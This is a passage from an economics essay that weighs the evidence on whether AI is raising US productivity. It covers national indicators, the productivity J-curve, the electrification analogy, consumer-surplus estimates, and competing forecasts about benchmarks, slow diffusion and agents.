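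The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 national indicators for signs that AI is transforming the US economy. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, showed no break from recent levels. One of the two indicators with strong evidence is the share of income going to owners of capital, but it was rising long before ChatGPT. The lab also defines transformation as explosive growth, and AI could be worth a great deal without causing that.

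A modest effect would be hard to detect in national data. If productivity growth varies by one percentage point from year to year for other reasons, a three-year average has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The Bank of England's estimate of AI's contribution, 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, is at most a third of that error.

### Why gains may come late

Electric power is the usual example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from one large engine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Rinehart (2026) points out in testimony to a US Senate committee that this required manufacturers to redesign their factories. The economic historian Paul David,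 whom Rinehart cites, dated the surge in US factory productivity to the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who switched to electric motors but kept the drive shafts built for steam power. However, a firm can change software much faster than it can rebuild a factory, so the 40-year delay with electricity isn't a forecast for AI.

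Reorganising also makes measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning how the firm works. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%, because the statistics don't count the redesign as output even though it is valuable. When the five workers return and the new methods raise everyone's output by 10%, measured productivity rises to $110,000 per worker.

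In the same way, unmeasured investment could hide a 2% gain from AI today if staff spent about 2% of their time, or 48 minutes a week, on that investment. That seems plausible for firms that are training people and rewriting procedures, as many Danish workplaces were, but less plausible for firms that have only bought subscriptions.

The J-curve is a weak argument on its own, because productivity would also be low if AI didn't help much. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure how many hours firms spend reorganising, then check whether the firms that spent the most later become more productive than the others.

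### Value that GDP does not count

Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a lease gets something useful, but no sale is counted in GDP. Economists call this kind of benefit "consumer surplus", the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay. Stanford HAI reports that the estimated annual consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States reached $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier.

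The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson made an earlier estimate of this kind. They offered people a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money, and varied the sum to find out how much compensation people would need. The average was $98 a month, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million US users. The AI Index figure appears to continue this work.

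Furman's figures imply a US GDP of about $34 trillion, so $172 billion is about 0.5% of that. This is of the same order of magnitude as the productivity gains firms report, but the two can't simply be added, because people who value a chatbot for shortening their working day may already be raising their employer's productivity. Some may also overstate how much money they would need to give up the tool for a month, since few have tried it.

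The one-year increase of $60 billion doesn't show that higher benchmark scores created the value. More people may have started using AI, or existing users may have found new uses for the models they had. Stanford HAI reports that the median value per user tripled, so user growth can't be the whole explanation. Better models, better apps and habit probably all contributed.

### Leading indicators or slow diffusion?

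Patwardhan and colleagues argue that adoption and GDP are lagging indicators, and that tests of economically relevant tasks can show what AI will be able to do before the effects reach the statistics. This is a good argument for building such tests, but a leading indicator also needs a reasonably stable lag between test scores and economic effects, and nobody has yet measured that lag for GDPval. GPQA is saturated, so it can hardly serve as a leading indicator any longer.

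Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in models, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that people and organisations have to learn by using a technology, and that they need evidence of safety before using it in work where errors are dangerous. Better models don't remove those delays, so they expect the full effects to take decades. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports a similar argument by economists, who describe the use of AI as "wide but shallow".

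Kevin Warsh argued that an AI productivity boom would make room for interest rate cuts. Academics polled by the Financial Times dismissed the claim, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*.

Others expect agents to remove the bottlenecks. An agent can connect old systems, draft the new procedures and test its own work, whereas a chatbot has to wait for an employee to ask it something. Start-ups can also build themselves around agents and take customers from firms that change slowly. Large technology companies are investing as if something like this will happen. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* calculates that the investment projected through 2027 makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7 times. But investors have been wrong before, and a boom in the AI sector might not spread to its customers.

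Published forecasts differ just as widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and Briggs and Kodnani's forecast that it will add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity. Over two years, those gains would be about 0.1% and 3%, although the two measures aren't quite the same.

The table shows roughly what each view implies for results by the end of 2028. The numbers are illustrative, and the people who hold these views haven't committed to them.

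| View | Productivity gain that firms credit to AI | Where gains should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Work benchmarks lead | 1% to 3%, following earlier gains in scores | Occupations where models already score well |
| Diffusion is slow | Below 1% | Low-risk work at firms that have reorganised |
| Agents remove the limits | Above 3% and accelerating | New firms, and firms that hand over whole processes |

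The executive surveys should be the quickest test, because Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat them twice a year. If gains stay below 1% while scores on work benchmarks keep rising, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A gain of 2% would fit the view that benchmark scores rise before economic gains do, but only if it appeared first in the occupations with the highest scores. Otherwise, it could equally be the result of firms slowly learning to use older models.

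Comparing industries would help distinguish slow adoption from weak models. If models do equally well on tests of medical and marketing work, but only marketing firms become more productive, safety requirements and approvals are a more likely cause of the gap than a lack of ability. If agents are removing the limits on adoption, the gap should shrink, and each new model should reach heavy use faster than the one before. Surveys would have to measure how many tasks agents finish without help, because hours of use are a poor measure when an agent works alone.

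The most convincing evidence would come from repeating the Danish study with company accounts and data from after 2025. Researchers could then see whether workplaces that adopted agents produced more than similar ones that didn't. If they also recorded which model each workplace used, they could test whether higher benchmark scores went with larger gains.
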